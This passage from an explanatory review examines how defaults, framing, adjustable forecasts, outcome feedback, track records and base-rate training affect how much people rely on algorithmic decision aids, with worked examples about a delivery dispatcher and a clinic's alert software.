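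After that, participants' choices depended mainly on the results they got. For some participants, the default always gave 0.1 points more than the alternative, and they accepted it 88–89% of the time over the 100 trials. For others, it gave 1 point less in 90% of trials and 10 points more in the other 10%. Following it was still slightly better on average (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1), but these participants accepted it only 36% of the time in the first experiment and 33% in the second. With preselection, acceptance fell from 90% to 38% by the third trial.

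Roth and colleagues attribute this to people's reliance on small samples of experience. If someone recalls five past trials at random, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of them had a rare large loss. In the other 59% of samples, the default looks like the worse option.

How long people keep following a decision aid's default therefore depends on how often the advice visibly helps, as well as on its average value. When the dispatcher and her aid disagree, the aid is right 71% of the time. In about 85% of random samples of five disagreements, it would be right at least three times, so feedback should mostly support the default. A default is less likely to last for software that advises a ten-minute brake check every morning and prevents a breakdown on one morning in fifty. Drivers would see the check wasted nearly every day and would probably start to skip it, even if the breakdowns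 cost far more than the time spent checking.

The experiment had no decision aid, and participants had no judgment of their own to set against the default. Roth and colleagues expect defaults to backfire only when the default gives people a way to pick the losing strategy, as it did here because the options' positions were random. Their model predicts that if the risky option had stayed on one side throughout, a default would still have helped slightly after 100 trials, with 46% choosing the safe option instead of 40%. A dispatcher has her own answer whether or not an option is preselected, so her situation looks closer to the case with fixed positions.

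### Describing the aid differently

Changing only the wording can have a large effect. For example, patients are much more likely to consent to a treatment when doctors quote survival rates instead of mortality rates. Most framing experiments on algorithms also add a claim, such as that algorithms are the usual way of doing the job, so they don't test wording alone.

Tariq and colleagues tested that claim in two studies with a total of 1,199 participants. In the first, participants read about a college that was reviewing how it screened applicants. They were told that either a human officer or an algorithm had done the screening for ten years, that about 85% of colleges used the same method, and that colleges depended on it. They then read about a test on 100 former applicants, in which either the officer or the algorithm missed 16 of the 30 who later failed to graduate. The second study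 had the same design, but the task was to find 30 faulty loudspeakers, and 12 were missed.

Participants rated the seriousness of the error, and their concern about it, from 1 to 6. When humans were the convention, they rated the algorithm's error in the admissions test at 5.01 and the officer's identical error at 4.23, a gap of 0.78. When algorithms were the convention, the gap shrank to 0.31. Most of the change came from the officer's rating, which rose to 4.60, while the algorithm's fell only to 4.91. In the loudspeaker study, the gap shrank from 0.69 to 0.23, and the two ratings moved toward each other by similar amounts. The effect was small in both studies, with the interaction between the convention and who made the error accounting for 1–2% of the variance not explained by the other factors (partial eta squared of 0.01 and 0.02).

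The effect on recommendations was larger. Calling algorithms the convention raised the share who would recommend the algorithm after seeing it err from 11% to 19% in the admissions study and from 6% to 31% in the loudspeaker study. The share who would recommend the human after seeing the human err fell much further, from 55% to 18% and from 48% to 7%. Participants could choose only between the two methods, so even when the algorithm was the convention, 81% and 69% of those who saw it err preferred the human. The framing stopped people from penalizing algorithms more than humans for a mistake, but most still rejected whichever method they had just seen err. Telling staff that "algorithms are standard here" will therefore probably do less to keep them using an aid after a visible mistake than the paper's headline result suggests.

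Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have inferred that the established method worked well or would be expensive to replace, so part of the effect may not be due to framing. The studies also combined three claims, so they can't show which one mattered. Like the survey by Bambauer and Risch, they collected opinions about fictional organisations, and participants didn't have to rely on an aid themselves.

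The "learning" label has better evidence behind it. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, labelled an algorithm as one that learns, to counter the belief that algorithms can't improve. In five studies on financial and healthcare tasks, with 1,167 participants and real incentives, people used the labelled algorithm more than the same kind of algorithm without the label. Once the advice's accuracy passed a threshold, use of the labelled algorithm also rose faster as accuracy improved. That second result is encouraging, since a label that only made people compliant would work just as well for poor advice. The label is honest only for an aid that keeps improving, so it shouldn't be used for a fixed formula.

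Other descriptions also seem to affect whether people use an aid. In experiments in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), labels changed people's choices between algorithmic and human forecasts. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* cites earlier findings that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they see the task as objective, and that describing a task differently can change how objective it seems. It also cites findings that people consider slowly produced forecasts less reliable and use them less. A firm could tell dispatchers, truthfully, that lateness depends mostly on distance, traffic and loading times, and it could speed up the program.

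### Letting people adjust the answer

Giving people a small say in the forecasts raised use the most. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast the percentiles of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5, losing $1 for each additional five percentiles of average error.

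When participants had to choose between a model's unchanged forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among participants who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Participants often changed the forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those with the 10-percentile limit moved them by 4.71 percentiles on average, and only 39% of those who chose the model with the 10-forecast limit used all ten changes. Both groups forecast more accurately and earned more than the participants who had to use the model unchanged or not at all.

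In a later study in the same paper, how much people could adjust the model did not affect how many chose it. In another study, people who could adjust the model kept their confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes. Those with a limit on their adjustments did better in the long run than those without one.

The dispatcher could already overrule her decision aid, so she never faced the choice that put off 68% of participants. The study still gives employers a reason not to make an unpopular aid compulsory. It also suggests that limiting how far users can depart from the advice may improve accuracy without deterring them from using the aid. Such a limit removes options, however, so it would not be a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

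The experiments differ a good deal in what they can say about reliance.

| Study | What people chose | Real stakes? | Share choosing the algorithm or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bambauer and Risch | Who should decide their imagined case | No | 42% when the human was the default, 62% when the algorithm was |
| Tariq and colleagues | Which method an imagined organisation should use after an error | No | 11% to 19% (admissions), 6% to 31% (loudspeakers) |
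| Chacon and colleagues | Whether to use an algorithm or its advice | Yes | Higher with the "learning" label |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) | Whether a model's forecasts would set their pay | Yes | 32% without adjustments, 73–76% with |
| Roth and colleagues | Which of two options to take, 100 times | Yes | 88–89% when the default always paid more, 33–36% when it only prevented rare losses |

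Only the studies by Chacon and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues observed people relying on an algorithm with money at stake. The 2018 experiment did not record people's own answers before they saw the model's forecast, and the two survey-based studies had no such answers to record, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for any of the three. This evidence therefore can't show whether a default makes people follow good advice or any advice regardless of quality, which leaves that question to theory.

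### When overruling the aid feels costly

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a user who treats the recommendation as the reference action. For this user, a mistake is worse after overruling the aid than after following it. This may be because a wrong override can lead to an audit or a reprimand at work, or because of loss aversion.

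Suppose the dispatcher has to decide whether to warn a customer that a delivery may be late. An unnecessary warning loses the firm 1 unit of goodwill, and a late delivery without a warning loses it 3. She should warn when the chance of lateness is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose she also expects an unpleasant talk with her manager if she ignores the aid's advice to warn and the van is late, and she counts that talk as a loss of 2 more units. Her threshold after such advice drops to 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. If she puts the chance of lateness at 20%, having already taken the advice into account, she warns, even though the firm's expected loss is 0.8 units with a warning and 0.6 without one.

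In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, when a failed override has worse personal consequences, people follow the advice at least as often, but their decisions never improve and can get worse. Decisions get worse because people act less on what they know and the aid does not. The harm tends to be larger in hard cases, where a mistake is likely whatever the person does. They also prove that in some settings any recommendation can be worse than none, which could not happen if people treated recommendations purely as information.

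These results depend on a user who already weighs the advice correctly. Some extra pressure can help someone who relies on it too little. Suppose the dispatcher gets a penalty of 1 for every wrong prediction, but 1 + x for a wrong prediction made against the aid. If she believes the aid is right in a share q of their disagreements, she follows it when q × (1 + x) is greater than 1 − q. The dispatcher who underrates the aid puts q at 44% and would start following it once x passed 0.27. The one who overrates herself puts q at 39% and would need x above 0.56. Either would then be right more often, because the aid is actually right in 71% of disagreements.

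But the same pressure acts on every case. She might have heard about a closed bridge that the aid has no data on, and correctly put the aid's chance of being right on that delivery at 40%. Any x large enough to make her follow the aid when she is overconfident and mistakenly puts its chance at 39% is also large enough to make her follow it here, where its advice is probably wrong.

### What a default adds to accuracy

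The effect on accuracy follows from the formula for the dispatcher's final decisions. If a default raises RAIR and lowers RSR, then

Change in accuracy = P(person wrong, aid right) × rise in RAIR − P(person right, aid wrong) × fall in RSR

A default that works without regard to whether the aid is right makes people follow it in an extra share d of all disagreements. RAIR rises by d and RSR falls by d, so the change is d × [P(person wrong, aid right) − P(person right, aid wrong)]. Adding the cases where both are right to each of the two probabilities turns them into the aid's accuracy and the person's accuracy, and leaves the difference as it was. Hence

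Gain = d × (accuracy of the aid − accuracy of the person)

The dispatcher is right 70% of the time on her own, and her aid is right 85% of the time. If preselection made her follow the aid in an additional 20% of their disagreements (the size of the effect that Bambauer and Risch found, used here for illustration), her accuracy would rise by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, from 76% to 79%. That gain is the net result of 51 extra right answers and 21 new mistakes per 1,000 deliveries. The next table repeats the calculation for aids of different quality, with the same dispatcher and independent errors.

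| Aid's accuracy | Right answers gained per 1,000 | Right answers lost per 1,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 75% | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 85% | 51 | 21 | 30 |
| 95% | 57 | 7 | 50 |

If a default makes people follow an aid 20 percentage points more often, and the aid is 5 points more accurate than they are, their accuracy rises by only 1 point. If the aid became less accurate than its users, the same default would lower their accuracy.

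The assumption that RSR falls as fast as RAIR rises may be too pessimistic. Inertia should have most effect on a user who is nearly indifferent, so if the dispatcher tends to be more confident when she is right, preselection will mostly change her wrong answers. When only the aid is right on 255 deliveries per 1,000 and only she is right on 105, the default would also not lower her overall accuracy unless RSR fell by more than 2.4 points for each point that RAIR rose. With the 75% aid, the limit is only 1.3 points. An employer can check whether the default helps by measuring both rates with preselection on and off.

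The formula also applies to each type of case separately, so a designer can use it to decide where to set a default. Suppose that a tenth of deliveries go over mountain roads, where the aid is right 60% of the time and the dispatcher 80%. On those roads, a default that raises how often she follows the aid by 20 percentage points lowers her accuracy by 4 points. Accuracy over all deliveries rises by 3 points if the employer preselects the aid's answer everywhere, and by 3.4 points if it leaves the mountain routes blank.

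McLaughlin and Spiess derive a similar design from their model, in which the aid returns "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. This removes the extra penalty for overruling the aid and lets users act on what they know themselves. A user who understands the rule also learns that the case is a close one. For both designs, the designer must know in advance where the aid is weak.

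## Do outcome feedback and track records teach people when to rely on an aid?

The dispatcher could instead learn for herself where the aid is weak, from outcome feedback or from a track-record display, which summarises how often the aid has been right, and perhaps how often she has. Either could also correct her false beliefs about the aid and herself. In experiments, though, feedback has sometimes made people use a good aid more and sometimes less.

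### How feedback should change a belief

Suppose the dispatcher thinks the aid is right 65% of the time, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already watched the aid on 10 deliveries. A standard rule for updating such a belief, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use as a benchmark, is

New estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the starting estimate, S is the number of cases that estimate counts as, and c and f are the numbers of times the aid has since been right and wrong. If the aid gets 17 of the next 20 deliveries right, her estimate should rise to (6.5 + 17) / 30, or 78%, and if it gets 170 of the next 200 right, to 84%. An error on the first delivery should lower her estimate from 65% to 59%, but an error after 200 deliveries should lower it by less than half a percentage point.

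She should do the same for her own record. Suppose she also starts out believing she is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, and gives that belief the same weight of 10 cases. The table shows what the rule would lead her to believe if she and the aid were each right at exactly their true rates and made independent errors.

| Deliveries with feedback | Her estimate of the aid | Her estimate of herself | How often she should expect the aid to be right when they disagree |
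|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 90% | 17% |
| 20 | 78% | 77% | 52% |
| 200 | 84% | 71% | 68% |
| True figures | 85% | 70% | 71% |

After 20 deliveries, she has barely enough reason to follow the aid, even though she has learned everything the evidence supports. After 200, she has a clear reason to follow it. She could skip most of this arithmetic by tallying who was right each time she and the aid disagreed, since that is the figure that matters for her decision.

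Small samples are a problem even for someone with no prior belief. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p observed in n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For 17 right out of 20, this gives about 16 percentage points, which puts the top of the range above 100% because the formula is crude for so few cases. A more careful method gives roughly 64% to 95%, so the aid could be no better than the dispatcher. For 170 out of 200, the margin is about 5 points, and the aid is clearly better than she is.

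Disagreements are rarer still, at about 7 in 20 deliveries. The aid is right in 71% of them, but over 7 disagreements there is still a 12% chance that she would be right more often. If a hundred dispatchers each tried the aid for 20 deliveries, about a dozen would get accurate feedback suggesting that their own judgment was better.

Learning where an aid is weak takes even longer. Only a tenth of deliveries go over mountain roads, so 200 deliveries include about 20 mountain ones. The aid is right on 60% of those, and the margin of error on 20 cases is about 21 points. She can learn that the aid is good overall long before she can tell that it does badly on mountain roads, unless she already has some reason to suspect it.

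### How feedback can discourage use of a good rule

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed people three grades from a student's report card and asked whether the student had made the honours roll. They also gave people a rule, to answer yes if at least two of the grades were As, that was right 70% of the time. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, report that most participants departed from the rule and scored lower than they would have by always following it. These included some who had read a warning that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. They also report that participants who received feedback departed from the rule more often than those who did not.

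Liang and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted the rule, trusted their own knowledge of college grades, or wanted to take on the challenge. Feedback could encourage any of these. It shows the rule failing on three cases in ten, and each failure looks like a chance to have done better. But it doesn't show when the rule will fail next. Someone who overrules this rule on a random 30% of cases is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for someone who always follows it. Overruling the rule helps only if the person can find a pattern in its errors, and three letter grades may not contain one.

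*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) later tracked this reaction one decision at a time as students played Rock–Paper–Scissors for money. People play this game in patterns, such as repeating a winning move, and the experimenters' algorithm had learned to exploit these patterns. In one part of the experiment, 88 players received the algorithm's advice for 50 rounds against human opponents who had no help. Each player chose a move, saw the recommendation, decided whether to switch, and then saw the result.

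Players rejected the algorithm's advice about half the time when it contradicted their first choice. Their average score was 50.13, where 50 was a tie. Following the advice consistently would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. Players did not follow the advice more as they gained experience. They rejected 33.8% of all advice in the first 25 rounds and 36.6% in the last 25. The gap between players who often rejected advice and those who rarely did also widened during the game.

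After following the advice, the players rejected the next piece of advice 21% of the time if they had won, 28% if they had drawn, and 33% if they had lost. After rejecting the advice, they rejected it again 55% of the time after a win, 56% after a draw, and 39% after a loss. So after a draw, players were less likely to keep following the algorithm than after a win, but about as likely to keep rejecting it. Gill and colleagues conclude that people judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves.

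But the algorithm's advantage in this game was too small for anyone to confirm from the results. Over 50 rounds, the margin of error on a 35% win rate is about 13 percentage points, and the advice raised the win rate by only about 4. Players were reacting mostly to luck, and early luck had lasting effects. The more often the algorithm had been right in the first five rounds, the less often players rejected its advice later (a correlation of −0.29). The more often it had been wrong in the first 25, the more often they rejected it afterwards (0.30). How often their own first choices had been right in the early rounds had no detectable effect on how often they rejected the advice. The players seem to have updated their view of the algorithm but not of their own ability. If so, this feedback would not correct a user's overconfidence.

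### More reliance, but little more accuracy

Feedback did increase reliance in a pair of larger experiments. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people on two online platforms to predict whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants read how the two had rated each other, gave a probability, saw an AI model's probability and then revised their own. They earned more for better predictions. The model classified about 79% of couples correctly in testing and was on average more accurate than the participants. Some participants learned the real outcome after each couple, some saw an explanation of the model's prediction, and others got both or neither.

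Feedback raised the weight people gave to the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of explanations was smaller and not reliable. But feedback reduced the error of people's final predictions by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the reduction was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Suppose someone first estimates 40% and the model predicts 60%. Moving to 80% overshoots the model, and moving to 30% goes against it. Without feedback, people overshot in 8.5% of cases and went against the model in 3.2%. With feedback, they overshot in 21.3% and went against it in 6.6%. Going against the model usually made predictions worse, and so did overshooting it by a wide margin. People may have overshot because the feedback was all or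 nothing. A couple either wanted a second date or did not, so a 60% forecast can seem too cautious in hindsight even when it was exactly right.

Ahn and colleagues also looked at how each outcome affected the next decision. With feedback, people who gave the model more weight on one couple tended to give it more weight on the next, which the paper interprets as trust building up over time. But when people moved toward the model's prediction and their own first answer turned out to have been better, they gave the model less weight on the next couple and made a less accurate prediction for that couple. Neither pattern was clear in the group without feedback. Feedback would increase reliance on a usually accurate aid by more than it reduced it, but people analysed only ten couples each, too few for the drops in reliance to average out.

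### Feedback against a persuasive chatbot

A conversational aid can argue its case, which gives it another way to keep people's trust after it errs. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a chatbot instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a chosen answer, right or wrong. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, for the wrong answer in all four, or, in some experiments, for each in two. In the fifth conversation the chatbot always disagreed with the participants, to test how far they would still follow it.

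The third experiment included 420 students, some of whom were randomly chosen to learn the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students got a one-line hint stating an answer instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

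| Earlier advice | Feedback after each question? | Gave up a correct answer after a conversation | Gave up a correct answer after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Wrong four times | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Right four times | No | 38% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | No | 48% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust a chatbot that had misled them. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the ten-point difference in favour of the inaccurate one was not statistically significant. Each conversation group had only about 40 to 60 people, so its percentages have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 16 points, but Jones and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their first two experiments.

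The 67% is not a success for feedback, because all of those students had been right before they switched to the chatbot's wrong answer. RSR was only 33% among students who had seen the chatbot succeed four times, compared with 62% among those who had received the same good advice without learning that it was good. In the dispatcher's terms, feedback taught the students how often to follow the aid but not when to follow it. They had correctly learned that the chatbot was usually right, but they applied that lesson to a case where it was wrong.

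Someone who knew only that the aid had been right all four times might reasonably follow it again. But four cases are weak evidence, and these students were 95% confident in their own answers. A better test of selective reliance would use a chatbot that is right on one recognisable kind of question and wrong on another, and check whether people learn the difference from feedback.

Reliance in these experiments also began high, which limits what they can show about underreliance. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants adopted the answer of a chatbot that was always right in 80% of first disagreements and 95% of disagreements in the fourth conversation. For a chatbot that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model and adults recruited online, 83% of participants adopted the chatbot's answer after their first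 disagreement with it. By the last conversation, 90% did so if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots mostly starts high and is then lost. In a stricter comparison, where the chatbot was equally likely to be arguing for the truth at both points, the rate for the chatbot with the perfect record rose from 74% to 90%, so success does seem to build some trust.

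Feedback therefore corrected overreliance more than underreliance in these experiments, partly because there was little underreliance to correct. The experiments also differ from most workplaces. Participants scored about 49% on the original questions, no better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help. A delivery program also does not try to persuade its user. The hint condition is closer to such a program, and even students who had seen four good hints in that condition gave up a correct answer only 25% of the time.

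Participants in the groups without feedback noticed some bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students accepted the chatbot's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Students who knew something about a question could often tell when the chatbot's argument was bad, but they did not then treat the chatbot as unreliable. Jobs without full feedback may produce the same pattern. A loan officer, for example, learns whether approved borrowers repay but never how refused applicants would have done, so she sees only some of the aid's errors.

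### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

Even prompt and complete feedback may not change people's stated beliefs. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On each trial, participants saw an AI system's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right in future.

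In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the reported belief did not change, and in 76.4% it changed by less than five points. Over all trials, beliefs moved about half as far as they should have under the benchmark rule (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, close to the benchmark. Leaving out the reports that did not move tends to raise the slope, so the higher figure does not show that people update almost perfectly once they start paying attention. Still, the split shows that an average of about half the benchmark change can hide a majority of reports that do not move and a minority that move about the right distance.

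Many of the reports that did not change may reflect rounding. Someone whose estimate is 70%, based on the equivalent of 10 cases, should raise it by less than 3 points after the system gets an answer right. If the estimate is still 70% ten trials later, it should rise by only about 1.4 points after a success. Few people would bother to move a slider by so little. Biswas and colleagues stress that their data cannot show whether people's beliefs stayed the same or changed slightly without being reported.

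Rounding cannot explain everything, though. Some participants never changed their reports in all 30 trials. They began about 30 points from the system's true accuracy on average, much like everyone else, and were still about 30 points off at the end of a task, compared with 21 for people who had changed their reports at least once. The outcomes they saw had clashed with their beliefs just as much, so they had reason to change. Low scores on a test of AI literacy or on the tendency to enjoy thinking did not predict who would never change their reports. The best predictor of a change was the size of the surprise on that trial. People also changed their reports slightly more often after the AI was wrong than after it was right, even when the surprise was equally large, which fits the results on vivid errors.

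For an employer, this suggests that feedback on single cases does little to help a dispatcher who already believes that the aid is right 65% of the time. When the aid gets a delivery right, she isn't surprised, and her belief should change too little for her to notice. Biswas and colleagues propose testing running summaries of performance instead. A single figure summarizing 200 deliveries can show her how much her belief should have changed in total.

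### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A track-record display shows users how often an aid has been right, so they don't have to keep count themselves. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Ming Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it. Ahn and colleagues also cite later work in which both had more influence than the model's stated confidence in its predictions.

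A stated accuracy figure can draw on thousands of cases, so it avoids the sampling problem, and it can prepare people for errors before they see any. It might have prevented some disappointment in the largest study by Dietvorst and colleagues, where people without experience expected far too much of the model. Accuracy that users observe themselves is harder to dismiss, because they do not have to take anyone's word for it, but they learn it slowly and their estimate has a large margin of error.

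People who have neither outcome feedback nor a track record use worse evidence. Ahn and colleagues describe a finding by Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin that people with little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This can badly mislead someone who is much less accurate than the aid. Per 1,000 deliveries, the dispatcher and her aid are both right on 595 and both give the same wrong answer on 45, so they agree 64% of the time. If she takes agreement as a measure of accuracy, she will conclude that the aid is right 64% of the time, when it is actually right 85% of the time. Even a perfect aid would agree with her only 70% of the time, so an improvement in the aid would hardly raise her opinion of it. She would need to learn that some of the disagreements are her own mistakes, and a display of both records could show her this.

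### Comparing the user's record with the aid's

Liang and colleagues made this comparison as easy as they could. Their aid was right 70% of the time, and they told participants so. In most of the experiments, participants judged whether some of the dots in a moving cloud were drifting left or right, and in one version they looked for signs of cancer in mammograms. The tasks mixed easy items, on which most people did far better than the aid, with hard items, on which people did barely better than guessing. Because the aid was equally accurate on both, the best strategy was to ignore it on the easy items and follow it on the hard ones.

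In the first experiment, the advice appeared automatically on some trials. On easy items, participants were right about 90% of the time and overruled the aid when it was wrong. The advice raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points on hard mammograms and by 4 on hard dot displays. But with the advice on screen they got only about 60% of the hard items right, although they could have got 70% right by always following it.

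In the second experiment, 162 students could see the advice only by pressing a key and waiting one second. They did so on a median of 7 of the 240 easy trials, but on 30–40% of the hard ones. The table compares their results with three simple strategies, using approximate accuracy figures from this experiment, in which easy and hard trials were equally common.

| Strategy | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Right overall |
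|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Never ask for advice | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Follow the aid on hard items only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| What participants did | 95% | 61% | 78% |

Participants achieved about half of the gain that perfectly selective use of the aid would have given them. This is among the clearest evidence that people can use an aid selectively, and that a user who is good at telling when she needs help can outperform an imperfect aid.

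It is less clear how much the comparison of records contributed. All participants knew the aid's accuracy, so the study had no comparison group without that information. The experimenters varied whether participants saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard items after every block of 80 trials, and this made no overall difference to how often they asked for help. Among students who had practised only on easy items, those who saw the summaries asked for help on 15% of trials, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students may have used the figures to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the aid.

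Practice on hard items worked better. Students who practised on a block of them, with feedback on every answer, later asked for advice on 40% of the hard trials, compared with 30% for those who had practised only on easy items. They apparently learned that they were bad at seeing the dots, which overconfident users need to know. Their ability to see the dots did not improve.

In the third experiment, all 65 participants saw the aid's accuracy next to their own after each block. One group also read that relying on the aid for hard items would get them 70% of those right, and saw after each block how much better or worse they would have done that way. This group asked for advice on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on hard items was 65% and 63%, respectively. The group with the extra help reached a target of 65%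 in more blocks (4.2 of 6 on average, compared with 3.3). With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it rules out the idea that people will follow a better aid as soon as they see the accuracy figures.

Participants could also check the aid by asking for its advice on easy items, where they already knew the answer. They did so on 11–17% of easy trials in the third experiment, although this took time and the advice could only mislead them. Liang and colleagues interpret some of these requests as testing. Such testing is a sensible way to build up a track record without feedback if the aid is about as accurate on easy cases as on hard ones, as it was here by design. The dispatcher could test her aid on short city trips where she is sure of the answer, but this would not show how accurate it is on mountain roads.

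Participants in these experiments could also tell easy items from hard ones at a glance, so they did not have to discover where the aid would help. The dispatcher's mountain routes are equally easy to recognise. In other jobs, the cases on which an aid fails may share no visible feature, which would make a split record impossible to construct.

Where such a split is possible, a display could use the same design. Of 400 deliveries, about 40 would go over mountain roads. The dispatcher would be right on about 32 of these and the aid on about 24. They would disagree on roughly 18, and she would be right on 13 of those. If a screen showed these counts beside those for other routes, she would see when to overrule the aid. But the employer chooses which figures appear and can steer her by that choice. A record that covers 400 deliveries is also slow to reflect changes in the aid.

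### Track records in the field

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late, noisy and affected by people's own actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers who used a scheduling tool on seven working days. The tool recommended hours to work and estimated what the driver would earn, using past earnings in the same city. Each evening, drivers reported how their earnings compared with the estimate, how much they trusted the tool, and whether they planned to rely on it the next day.

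Drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated trusted it about half a point more on a five-point scale, though this gap narrowed over the week. At the same level of stated trust, they were also about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool the next day. In interviews, three drivers said that their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. The same early sensitivity appeared in the Rock–Paper–Scissors experiment, and it is just as risky here because one slow evening is weak evidence about whether an estimate of average earnings is accurate.

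How the tool presented its estimates also affected reliance. Showing a range raised drivers' trust before they had used the tool, from 3.3 to 4.2 on the five-point scale. The range ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, so a below-average shift could still fall within it. Drivers who saw daily totals instead of a weekly one, or a range with more cautious wording, did not report more trust than those with the basic version, but they were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool. Each version had only about a dozen drivers. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the seven days, and the measure counted those who dropped out as not relying on the tool, so some of the difference may reflect willingness to finish the study.

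The drivers' test of the tool, which Chen and colleagues call perceived accuracy, was also biased in its favour, because it counted the tool as accurate on any day when a driver earned at least the estimate. If the tool estimated $100 and the driver made $180, the estimate would pass despite being badly wrong. The easiest way to make a tool look accurate on this test is to lower its estimates, but low estimates could keep drivers at home on evenings that would have paid well. A fair track record would therefore count estimates that are too low as errors too.

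## Can training in base rates correct distrust of an aid?

Even a complete track record can lead people to distrust a good aid if the condition it detects is rare. The base rate is how common a condition is before any test or advice. When it is low, most alerts from a good aid are false, and a user who doesn't expect this may decide that the aid is useless.

Suppose a clinic's software flags patients who may have a certain illness, and a doctor decides whether to send each of them for a definitive scan. Ten in every 1,000 patients are ill. The software flags 9 of those 10, along with 89 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of the 98 flagged patients (about 9%) are ill. Of the 902 patients it does not flag, one (about 0.1%) is ill.

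The doctor gets about ten false alarms for every real one, but the software is still very useful to her. It reduces the number of patients she has to scan to find one who is ill from 100 to 11. Whether the alerts are worth acting on depends on how bad it is to miss an illness. Suppose each scan carries a penalty of 1 and each missed illness a penalty of 50. Scanning the flagged patients then gives a total penalty of 148, made up of 98 for the scans and 50 for the ill patient the software missed. Scanning nobody gives 500, and scanning everybody gives 1,000. With these penalties, a scan is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 2% (1/50). Flagged patients have a risk of about 9% (1/11), so the doctor should scan all of them.

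She cannot see much of this value from her own experience. She learns of the 89 false alarms from the scans, but nothing draws her attention to the 901 healthy patients the software correctly left unflagged. An overall accuracy figure would not help, because the software is correct for 910 of 1,000 patients, while a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 990. A track-record display for an aid like this should therefore give separate counts for flagged and unflagged patients.

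False alarms reduce a doctor's trust most when she doesn't expect them. The software flags 90% of ill patients, but only 9% of the patients it flags are ill, and the two figures are easy to confuse. A doctor who confuses them expects about 18 of her first 20 alerts to be real, when she should expect about 2. There is a 15% chance that none of the 20 will be real. She would then probably think the software was broken, much as people in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues lost confidence in a model they had expected to be nearly perfect. If she had worked out the 9% beforehand, she could put 20 false alarms in a row down to bad luck.

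However, people usually give too little weight to how common a condition is, which makes them take alerts too seriously. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result do, but doctors often answer 80%. When professionals and laypeople were told a computer system's verdict on a mammogram, the system's error rates and the prevalence of cancer, both groups overestimated the chance of cancer, whether or not the system had flagged the image. Base-rate neglect did not fully explain their errors.

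Training in base rates will therefore make many people trust an alert less. It should increase reliance mainly among people who have given up on an aid because of its false alarms, or who would otherwise do so later. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes the same point about medical tests, that a low base rate is a reason to interpret a positive result with care, not to dismiss the test.

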